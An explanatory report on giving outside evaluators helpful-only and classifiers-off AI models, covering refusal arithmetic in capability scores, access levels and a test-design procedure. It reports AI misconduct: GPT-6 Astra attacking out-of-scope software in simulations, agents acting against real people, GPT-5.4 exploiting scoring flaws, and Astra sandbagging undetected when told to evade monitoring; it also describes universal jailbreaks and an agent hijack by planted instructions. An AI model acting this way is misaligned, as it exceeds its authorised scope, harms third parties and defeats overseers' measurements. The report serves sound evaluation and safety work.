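# Giving outside safety evaluators access to helpful-only and other non-public AI models

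## The models outsiders are given and who tests them

AI companies sometimes ask outsiders to test a model for dangerous abilities, and for some of those tests they provide versions that the public never gets. For example, outside organisations tested GPT-5, the language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, for cybersecurity and biosafety risks both with and without its safety mitigations, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testing without the mitigations gives an idea of what the model can do at all, and testing with them gives an idea of how much of that a customer could get out of the product.

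Some other testers in the same round could read GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that users normally do not see in raw form. OpenAI said it gave this access because some signs of sandbagging (a model underperforming on purpose when it detects a test) or scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) may appear only in that text. The company also supplied early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and some of its own test results. Where testers needed it, OpenAI agreed to zero data retention, meaning that it did not keep their prompts or the model's outputs. A panel of subject experts tried out biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones.

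### The layers of a deployed model

A non-public variant is any version or configuration of a model that the public cannot use. These variants lack different things, depending on how the developer builds its commercial model.

Development starts with a base model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next piece of text. It has absorbed a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it continues a prompt instead of responding to it. Given a question, it may produce more questions. The developer therefore trains it further, in a stage called post-training. Part of post-training makes the model helpful by teaching it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and carry out tasks. Another part teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a nerve agent. In practice, developers mix these two kinds of training, so describing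 them as separate layers is a simplification.

The layers described so far are in the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and the remaining layers are outside it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model (the trained network) from the system (the model plus its user interface, data pipelines and safety filters). The filters include classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block whatever they rate as dangerous. Monitoring programs look for patterns of misuse, and account rules let the company ban the people responsible. "Safeguards" covers all of these layers, from refusal training to account bans.

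The outermost layers of safeguards can provide much of the protection. From May 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Its testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past the safeguards on almost any harmful request. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. By the end, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, but UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts.

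### Helpful-only models and classifiers-off configurations

A helpful-only model is a separate set of weights that the developer has trained to answer any request without refusing. OpenAI says only that this behaviour comes from post-training methods. A helpful-only model differs from a base model, which also does not refuse but has never learned to follow instructions reliably.

A classifiers-off configuration is the same model customers use, with no retraining, but with the separate screening programs disabled. The model may still refuse requests, because its tendency to refuse comes from its weights, which disabling those programs doesn't change.

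Suppose a tester asks for help with a step in growing a dangerous pathogen. The public product will probably refuse. If it does not, a classifier may block the answer, and a monitor may flag the account if the tester keeps trying. With the classifiers off, the model will probably still refuse, but the tester will see the answer if they find a wording that gets around the refusal. A helpful-only model will attempt an answer, though the answer may be poor, and the classifiers may still block it if the developer has left them on. To see the model's unobstructed attempt, the tester needs a helpful-only model with the classifiers off.

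| What the tester uses | Which layer it lacks | What a harmful request usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | None | A refusal or a block |
| Classifiers-off configuration | Screening of inputs and outputs | Often a refusal; an answer if the tester gets round it |
| Helpful-only model, classifiers on | Refusal training | An attempted answer, which a classifier may block |
| Helpful-only model, classifiers off | Refusal training and screening | An attempted answer |
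| Ordinary model with account bans off | Enforcement against the user | The same as the public product, with no limit on retries |
| Unreleased checkpoint | Depends on when the developer saved it | Varies |

Published accounts do not always distinguish between these. OpenAI's phrase for the GPT-5 tests, "with and without safety mitigations", fits several rows of the table. OpenAI described its work with UK AISI more carefully, listing helpful-only variants separately from the selective disabling of mitigations and enforcement. But it said the helpful-only variants had only "certain guardrails removed", which is weaker than answering any request. When a result comes from a model "without safeguards", it matters which ones were missing, because a refusal in the transcript can look a lot like an inability.

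Some non-public variants are meant for selected customers rather than evaluators. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes a model version with looser limits on cyber requests, which OpenAI offers to people defending computer networks through its Trusted Access programme. A version with strong safeguards goes to a wider public. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release and offered it to around 40 companies and organisations. These customers want to use the models for their own work and have no duty to report on how dangerous the models are.

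### Who the evaluators are

Among evaluators, government institutes have the closest ties to national security expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to a count cited by Hurel and colleagues. It has credited both OpenAI and Anthropic with giving it in-depth access, including non-public tooling and details of safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with developers that are discussed below.

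Outside government, METR, a non-profit, measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own, and Apollo Research specialises in tests for scheming. Irregular, a company, concentrates on cybersecurity. OpenAI counted SecureBio's test of practical virology knowledge among the outside evaluations of its models. For tests like these, an evaluator has to set up an evaluation environment (the computers, networks and tools in which the model runs during the test) and then work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get the model's best performance.

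For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of individual subject experts to work through biological scenarios they devised themselves, from start to finish, on a helpful-only model. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also noted where the guidance was specific and step-by-step and where it was only a summary. This approach brings in practical knowledge that a fixed set of test questions may miss. However, the scores for novices are experts' estimates, and no novices took part in the exercise OpenAI describes.

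### What outside testing is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms develop the models in question, sorts outside assessment by three functions.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may re-run the developer's tests, review whether the tests measure what they are meant to, or look for weak steps in the whole argument from evidence to safety conclusion. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI worried that somebody could retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks, so it retrained the model adversarially itself to estimate the worst case. Few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI gave outside assessors its methods and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations, some of which changed the final procedure. Assessors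 doing this kind of review need a lot of information but may not need to run the model.

Robustness means testing the same safety claims by independent methods, which the assessor chooses. UK AISI's search for jailbreaks is an example. This function most often requires unusual model variants, because an outsider with access to only the finished product cannot test other versions.

The third function is supplementation, in which outside evaluators provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum mentions highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may not have the necessary data.

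The Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work to a high standard, that technical standards are not settled, and that results are difficult to compare between assessors. Its account is also the tested companies' description of their own practice. It presents outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, which developers use "where appropriate". Anyone who thinks companies should not choose when outsiders check them will find that this phrase gives developers too much discretion.

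### CAISI's agreements with developers

The American government's evaluator has changed its name twice since 2024. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates to August 2024. Later, under the name CAISI, it renegotiated both agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

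NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. It also says developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, so the GPT-5 arrangement was not an isolated case. It does not specify whether these were helpful-only models, models with classifiers turned off, or both. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part.

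By late November 2026 the organisation had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name follows an executive order that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's mandate as establishing voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre is to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

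The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can choose not to share a helpful-only model. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models, which is also voluntary. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date.

The centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and runs on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story fear political pressure on the findings, while others think closeness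 to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The public currently learns little about what the government finds when it tests a model with its safeguards removed.

### When a tester gets more than the public version

Evaluators can do plenty of useful testing without a special variant. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand how the product worked, but the team later found two new security flaws by attacking the released version. The team combined them with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and could then take control of the computer systems the agent had access to. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

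OpenAI set out its rule for outside assessors in November 2025. By default, they get models, and information about models, that are "intended to be public or production-ready". When an evaluation requires it, OpenAI gives deeper access, for example to a helpful-only model or to non-public information. It does so under strict security measures, which it continues to update as models grow more capable and testing needs change. The rule seems reasonable, but it contains no test for when an evaluation "requires" deeper access, and OpenAI makes that decision because it holds the models.

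The rule concerns which model a tester uses. How much of that model the tester can see is a separate choice. Access ranges from black-box (outputs only) through grey-box (some view of the internals) to white-box (everything, including the weights). A tester with a helpful-only model may still see only its outputs. Some companies have begun to agree to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a longer period with access to its staff and systems.

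Deeper access needs strict security because the variant most useful for studying a model's dangers is also the most dangerous if stolen. Evaluators use a helpful-only model to see what the model could do for an attacker, and an attacker who stole its weights would get the same help without having to bypass refusals. A stolen password could also give an attacker this help temporarily, if the account had access to a helpful-only model with its classifiers and bans switched off.

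A model may also do damage without being stolen. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to. The agencies had pre-deployment agents "with reduced safeguards" particularly in mind, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Hurel and colleagues find that the security risks of outside access remain poorly understood. Developers therefore restrict access for fear of a leak, and evaluators lack the information they need for a proper assessment.

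## Deciding whether a test needs safeguards removed

An evaluator can usually tell whether a test requires a helpful-only model by writing down the claim the test should support. Suppose a model scores 30% on a set of questions about dangerous pathogens. Someone might cite that score to show that the model knows little about pathogens, that its refusals work, or that people using the finished product will rarely get dangerous help from it. One score can't support all of these, because each claim has to be tested on a different configuration of the model.

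### Matching the model to the claim

*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts the claims behind most evaluations into three groups. A capability claim is that a model can do some task when the evaluator tries hard to get its best performance. A safeguard claim is that the protections withstand some kind of attack. A comparison claim is about how different models perform under the same conditions.

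OpenAI then matches each claim to a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that surround a model while it works. Capability tests should use the strongest harness a capable user could reasonably put together. Comparisons should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and safeguard tests should use the strongest credible attack. This guidance is mostly about harnesses, but the same reasoning applies to choosing which version of the model to test, and OpenAI lists refusals among the things that can invalidate a result.

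The developer should remove refusals and classifiers when an evaluator is testing a claim about what the model can do, because they interfere with the measurement. To test a claim about the safeguards themselves, the evaluator needs them on and configured as they will be for customers.

In its guidance, OpenAI does not try to settle how outsiders should test a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do as opposed to what it can do. The sensible starting point for these tests is the release candidate, the version that the developer intends to ship. Training a model never to refuse may also change its other behaviour, and the evaluator would then be describing a model that no customer will use.

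| Claim | Version to test | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | Helpful-only model with classifiers off | Counting refusals as inability |
| The safeguards stop people from getting X | Release configuration with the safeguards on | Using a weak attack |
| The released model tends to do Y | Release candidate | Using a helpful-only model as a stand-in |
| Model A is better at X than model B | The same kind of variant for both | Comparing models that refuse at different rates |

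A good safeguard test leaves the safeguards on and attacks them with realistic effort. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its specialists found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, build a harness that applied the jailbreak automatically through long sessions. A tester who used only simple prompts might have reported in good faith that the safeguards held, but the result would only have shown resistance to simple prompts. OpenAI also warns that testers can exaggerate the danger by giving the attack a far larger budget than any real attacker would have.

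### How refusals blur a score

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks, and the model solves 30, fails 20 and refuses 50. Its true ability could be anywhere from 30%, if it would have failed every task it refused, to 80%, if it would have solved them all. If the developer has decided that a model solving 50% of these tasks is dangerous enough to need stricter controls, the evaluator can't tell whether this model needs them.

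If a model solves S tasks out of N and refuses R, its ability on that set lies between S/N and (S + R)/N. The width of this range is the refusal rate, so adding tasks does not narrow it if the proportions stay the same. A model that solves 30% of tasks and refuses 50% would still have a range of 30% to 80% with 1,000 tasks.

Reducing the range to a single number can mislead. Counting refusals as failures gives 30%, which fairly describes what a user got from that product with those prompts but doesn't measure the model's ability. Leaving out the refused tasks gives 30 out of 50, or 60%, which puts the model over the threshold. That figure is right only if the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. There is little reason to expect this, because developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests, and those may be harder or easier than the rest.

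A better approach is to run the 50 refused tasks again on a helpful-only model with its classifiers off. If it solves 20 or more of them, the total reaches 50 and the model meets the threshold. If it solves 12, the total is 42 and the model falls short. Both conclusions assume that the helpful-only model is about as capable as the ordinary one, which the evaluator has to check separately.

Evaluators can often get an answer without access to a version of the model that has its safeguards removed. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. A model that solves 65 and refuses 15 is over the threshold even if it would have failed all 15. If it solves only 10 and refuses 15, its score could not exceed 25% even with no refusals. Both results are subject to sampling error, which is up to about ten points either way with 100 tasks. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples were compromised by refusals,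 and readers can use that number to work out the range of possible scores.

The calculation depends on counting refusals correctly, which is hard because a model may avoid a request without openly declining it. For example, it may give a vague summary where the task needed exact steps, and a grader may mark that as a failure rather than a refusal. If 10 of the 20 failures in the example were such evasions, the upper limit would rise from 80% to 90%. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that access to the chain of thought can help an evaluator distinguish refusal from inability.

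The count of solved tasks can also be wrong in ways that removing safeguards would not fix. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring.

Refusals also distort comparisons between models. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, model A solves 30 and refuses 50, while model B solves 40 and refuses 10. B scores higher, but without refusals A might solve as many as 80 and B at most 50. The same distortion could easily affect comparisons between successive models from one company. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. If newer models block more requests, a comparison made with the safeguards on could hide an increase in ability.

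### Refusals in long tasks

Many dangerous capability tests now involve agents, which work through a task in many steps, and a single refusal can end the attempt. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model has a 5% chance of refusing at each one, and any refusal ends the run. Only about 36% of runs (0.95^20) will get through every step without a refusal. If the model would have succeeded in 80% of runs had it never refused, the evaluator will record a success rate of about 29%.

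Smaller refusal rates also matter in long tasks. If a model refuses 1% of the time at each step, about 82% of runs get through 20 steps without a refusal, but only 37% get through 100. An evaluator might reasonably ignore a 1% refusal rate in a question-and-answer test, but the same rate could dominate the results of a long agent test.

This calculation assumes that refusals at different steps are independent, which they probably are not. Some tasks may trigger a refusal almost every time and others almost never. If so, more runs will be free of refusals than the formula predicts for the same average rate, but the refusals will be concentrated in particular tasks, possibly the ones the evaluator cares about most.

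If the harness retries each refused step once, and the two attempts are independent, the chance of getting stuck at a step falls from 5% to 0.25%, and about 95% of runs get through all 20 steps. But if the model is refusing because of something already in the conversation, it will probably refuse again. Evaluators should record where each run stopped and whether a retry changed anything. If retries clear nearly all the refusals, the ordinary model may be good enough for the test.

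If 36% of runs contain no refusal, an attacker who can retry without limit will need about three attempts, on average, to get one. A refusal rate that ruins a capability measurement may therefore still be weak protection, unless monitoring or account bans stop the attacker from retrying. For a similar reason, OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success alongside the success rate. A low success rate may still matter if a real attacker could afford the repeated attempts.

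### Tests of ability with safeguards removed

In October 2024, after about a year of testing, UK AISI published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which lists the access it had found it needed. It wanted a helpful-only version of each model alongside the "helpful, honest and harmless" version that the developer planned to deploy. It also wanted to turn safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. AISI argued that evaluators must bring out a model's full capabilities to judge both the level of risk and whether the existing protections are sufficient. AISI was drawing on experience, gave no figures for how far scores moved between variants, and benefits from wider access, but the refusal arithmetic independently supports the same conclusion.

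Anthropic does something similar in its own testing. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model) describes tests on several helpful-only snapshots, several snapshots that had been through broad safety training, and the final release candidate, to track how capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks changed during training. For tests involving agents, Anthropic sampled from each snapshot several times. If the helpful-only snapshots do well on a dangerous task and the release candidate does badly, Anthropic has reason to suspect that the low score comes from safety training and not a lack of ability.

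The biology panels that OpenAI ran for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 show why a helpful-only model suits open-ended expert work. A refusal halfway through a scenario would have cut it short, and the experts would have been grading the safeguards. OpenAI distinguishes this work from red teaming, where testers try to break specific safeguards, and it used the panels' findings in its overall assessment before deployment. The scores help show how useful the model's guidance would be to someone who gets it, but the panels could not judge how easily a novice could get it from the public product.

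A more recent capability test had a clearer result. In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported results from a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards on all three OpenAI models it tested. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

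Using the same configuration for all three models makes the comparison easier to trust. Because the safeguards were off, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are better explained by inability than by blocked attempts, although the phrase "cyber safeguards" leaves some doubt about whether the models could still refuse.

AISI states that the results do not describe how the models perform with safeguards engaged, as they would be in public deployment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion, and that a misconfiguration let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. The test is good evidence that the Astra models can take over a network like this one. An attacker using the public product would face safeguards that the test left out, and many real companies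 would have defenders monitoring their networks.

### Tests of what a model attempts

Evaluators sometimes remove safeguards to observe a model's behaviour, but a helpful-only model is usually the wrong choice for that purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a September 2026 test of a model's behaviour. AI systems taking cybersecurity tests had previously attacked real targets outside the scope of those tests, and AISI wanted to see whether Astra would do the same. It tested Astra before public release in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so no action reached a real system.

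AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers because they are meant to block cyberattacks and would have hidden what the model attempted. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

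The test's automated replies may have contributed to the 29.2% rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, was told to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, since the model may have noticed signs that the environment was not real and behaved differently. Completing an attack also takes skill as well as inclination, so GPT-5.5's rate of zero does not prove that it was better behaved. Finally, 29.2% is not the rate customers should expect, because OpenAI's standard safeguards include classifiers intended to block this behaviour.

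OpenAI gave a more favourable account of Astra's behaviour in its system card, reporting that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is compatible with AISI's finding because the tests covered different settings. OpenAI based its simulation on its staff's ordinary work, while AISI chose the kind of cybersecurity test in which earlier agents had gone wrong. A model could improve in the first setting and get worse in the second. A report on a model's behaviour should therefore name the setting as well as the variant, and neither test supports a claim as broad as "the released model stays within its scope".

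Turning off classifiers also removes a barrier between the model and the outside world. AISI reported that in a July 2026 evaluation with the classifiers off and internet access on, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A full simulation avoids that danger but gives the model more clues that it is in a test.

### Where a helpful-only model can mislead

A helpful-only model may be a poor substitute for the model that people are worried about. It may be weaker or stronger than the released model because the developer trained it differently or made it from an earlier snapshot. AISI faced a similar problem when it considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which closely resemble the final version and are available sooner. It said that how to define sufficient similarity is an open scientific question.

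Evaluators can check for a difference in ability by giving both models harmless tasks that need similar skills and that neither will refuse. For a biology test, these might be ordinary laboratory planning problems. Evaluators need a fairly large number of tasks. If each model attempts a different set of 200 and solves around 70% of them, a gap of up to about 9 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Giving both models the same tasks usually allows a finer comparison. If the helpful-only model does clearly worse, the evaluator should treat its score on the dangerous tasks as a lower bound. Equal scores are encouraging but can't rule out a difference limited to the dangerous subject.

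Even with a perfectly matched helpful-only model, a test measures only what the model can do with the effort the evaluator has put in. In one UK AISI cyber test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound. Some helpful-only models still refuse occasionally, so the evaluator should count refusals again and recalculate the range.

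The helpful-only model may also have different general tendencies from the released model. Its developers have trained it to go along with requests that the released model would decline, and that willingness may carry over into how it treats instructions, permissions or limits on its task. An evaluator who sees a helpful-only model do something alarming should repeat the scenario on the release candidate before drawing conclusions about the product. Good behaviour needs the same check, since nobody has shown that the two models always differ in the same direction.

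Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a harder problem, because a model without refusals can still give wrong answers on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this in a scenario where the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its deployment. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a related task. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed moderate or strong signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. The result is only partly reassuring, because the model may have answered honestly because it recognised the test.

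Reading the chain of thought helps here, but it is not a complete check. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring. This does not show that Astra does so without such instructions.

Evaluators with fine-tuning access can also train the model briefly on correct solutions to similar tasks. If its score rises much more than such brief training could plausibly explain, the model probably had the ability already. They can also look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy questions in a dangerous subject while solving harder ones, or scoring far below an earlier snapshot. None of these checks can prove that a model is not holding back.

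Finally, a helpful-only result doesn't show how well the safeguards work, because they were removed for the test. The developer needs to test the release configuration separately. The helpful-only model is still useful in that test as a baseline. Jailbreaks sometimes produce a compliant but poor answer, and comparing it with the helpful-only model's answer to the same request shows how much of the dangerous capability the attacker recovered.

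### Reviewing the developer's own experiment

Some claims require a stronger test than evaluating a helpful-only model. For example, anyone who has the weights of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss can remove its refusals and also train it on new material to give it new skills. OpenAI wanted to know whether such training could bring gpt-oss to "High" capability, a level defined in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks. To find out, someone had to do the malicious training as well as a skilled attacker would.

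OpenAI did this training itself and asked outside assessors to review it. The material it shared included records of the model's evaluation runs. OpenAI recorded which of the assessors' recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected others.

OpenAI chose a review on the grounds that few outsiders could have repeated the experiment, which seems right for work of that size. An underpowered attempt could even have done harm, because its low score would have looked like independent confirmation that the model was safe. It was a better use of the assessors' time to look for weaknesses in an experiment that was large enough to be informative.

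A review is also limited because the assessors depend on the developer for the data and for the choice of what to test. They can notice a poor training set, a badly scored task or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but they are unlikely to find a dangerous ability that the developer did not test for. Complete run records are more useful to them than a summary of scores, and they would learn even more if they could choose a few extra tasks for the developer to run.

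Review is better when a test requires training or computing power that the evaluator doesn't have, or when no suitable outside test exists yet. OpenAI hopes to use it in both situations. When an evaluator could run the test properly with a helpful-only model, review is a weaker substitute, and a developer's preference for it should not be decisive.

### A short decision procedure

1. Write the claim in one sentence, together with the threshold or decision that depends on it.
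2. If the claim is about safeguards, test the configuration that customers will get, with the strongest realistic attack. Turn off individual layers only to find out which of them is doing the work.
3. If the claim is about behaviour, test the release candidate in a stated setting. Turn off the classifiers only if the question is what the model attempts, and contain the test accordingly.
4. If the claim is about ability, start with a pilot on the ordinary model. Count the tasks it solved, failed and refused, and include evasive answers among the refusals. If both ends of the range fall on the same side of the threshold, no special variant is necessary.
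5. If the threshold falls inside the range, find out what is stopping the model. Where classifiers are blocking the answers, ask the developer to turn those off first. Where the model itself is refusing and retries do not help, ask for a helpful-only model as well.
6. Compare the helpful-only model with the ordinary one on harmless tasks, count any refusals that remain, and look for signs of deliberate underperformance.
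7. If the experiment needs resources that only the developer has, review the developer's version and ask for the full run records.
8. Report the exact variant, the safeguards that were on or off, the harness, the budget and the number of refusals next to the score.

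## Choosing how much access, information and time to give

Once an evaluator knows which version of a model a test needs, the evaluator and the developer still have to agree on how much of the model the evaluator can see and change, what the developer will disclose about it, and how long the test can take. Charnock and colleagues treat these as separate dimensions, which they call model access, model information and evaluation time. A developer can be generous in one and strict in another, for instance by giving an evaluator a month with a model while disclosing almost nothing about its training.

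### Model access

With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. Charnock and colleagues count the raw chain of thought as part of this access, and it is often the most useful addition. When a model reports that it found no solution to a task, its final answer looks the same whether it held back or lacked the ability. If its reasoning contains a correct solution that it left out of the answer, the model refused or held back. If the reasoning goes from one wrong idea to another, the model probably lacked the ability. Checkpoints let an outside evaluator compare stages of training, as Anthropic does with its own snapshots.

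Grey-box access gives evaluators a limited ability to see or change a model's internals. Log-probabilities are one useful example. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. A black-box tester sees only the token the model picked, and has to estimate the probabilities by asking many times. If a model chooses the right answer to a multiple-choice question 60% of the time, 100 samples give only a rough estimate of that figure, whereas log-probabilities often show it after one query.

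Log-probabilities save the most sampling when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of issuing a destructive command at a certain point in a task. An evaluator would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once, but could estimate its probability almost immediately from log-probabilities. In practice, there are many ways to write a destructive command, and the evaluator has to add up the probabilities of all of them. If the model reasons before it acts, the probability also depends on what it happened to write in its reasoning, so the evaluator still needs a fair number of samples.

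Evaluators can fine-tune a model to test for hidden ability. If customers can fine-tune the model too, this also shows what customers could make it do. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published a standard for outside evaluations, recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when customers have it.

Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can run checks that don't depend on what the model writes. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. To build one, researchers record activations while the model processes two sets of prompts, such as obvious tests and ordinary requests, and train the probe to tell the sets apart. They can then run it on new transcripts to estimate when the model is treating its situation as a test. The probe may learn to detect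 something else, such as the stilted style in which people write test questions, so researchers need to check it on examples where style and situation don't match.

White-box access lets the evaluator read and change the model's activations, and fine-tune the model towards any objective that can be written as a formula. It also includes gradients, which show how a small change to the model or its input would change its output. An evaluator with gradients can search for jailbreaks systematically instead of guessing at wordings.

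### Depth of access and removal of safeguards

Black-box access is not necessarily safer than white-box access. Charnock and colleagues put helpful-only models and models with their classifiers switched off at the black-box end of the scale, because the evaluator sees only outputs, but they warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. Someone who could read the ordinary model's activations would learn more about how the company built it but get less direct help with an attack.

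Developers should decide separately which safeguards to remove and how deep the access should go. Testing whether a model can plan a biological attack may require a helpful-only version but no access beyond its outputs. Evaluators who want to know whether the released model recognises evaluations may need its activations, with every safeguard still on. Security rules that get stricter only as access gets deeper will protect the helpful-only model too weakly.

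Unfiltered fine-tuning involves both choices at once, because an evaluator who can train a model on any data can train away its refusals. A developer that grants this access should take the same precautions as for a helpful-only model, even if the developer never supplies one.

### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues sort non-public information into four types, each of which a developer can disclose in more or less detail.

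Information about training data helps an evaluator judge what the model could have learned. At a minimum, the developer can list the topics and sources it excluded and the dual-use topics (with both peaceful and harmful uses) it kept. A more detailed account would add the share of dual-use material in the data and an estimate of how much excluded material got past the filters. If a developer says it removed most virology papers, an evaluator would expect a low score on virology questions, and a high score would suggest that the filtering failed.

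Evaluators can learn what the finished product can do from its deployment configuration. The easiest part to share is the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message. The prompt may tell the model not to discuss some subject, and an evaluator who hasn't seen that instruction could think the model doesn't know the subject. A fuller disclosure also covers sampling settings, non-public tools and the design of the software that runs the model as an agent.

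Seeing the developer's test results helps outside evaluators interpret their own. The developer can state its results without supporting detail, describe its methods and sample sizes as well, or share full reports with transcripts. Transcripts are most worth asking for when results conflict. They may contain hazardous details, but the developer can often redact these without making the results harder to check.

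Developers can share anything from a list of their safeguards to classifier error rates, exact thresholds and the hostile prompts used in training. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with classifier scores and records of known vulnerabilities. Such information helps testers find weaknesses quickly, but it can also make an attack look easier than it would be for an outsider, so testers should report what they knew when they found a jailbreak.

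### Evaluation time

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks. They seldom have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. A run may fail because a tool is broken rather than because the model is weak, and finding the cause takes time. A short evaluation can therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities, although missing an ability is probably the more common mistake.

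Longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so that after four weeks the evaluator has tested a version rather different from the one customers will get. To reduce this problem, a developer can freeze one version for the main test and leave a few days to repeat the most important tasks on the release candidate.

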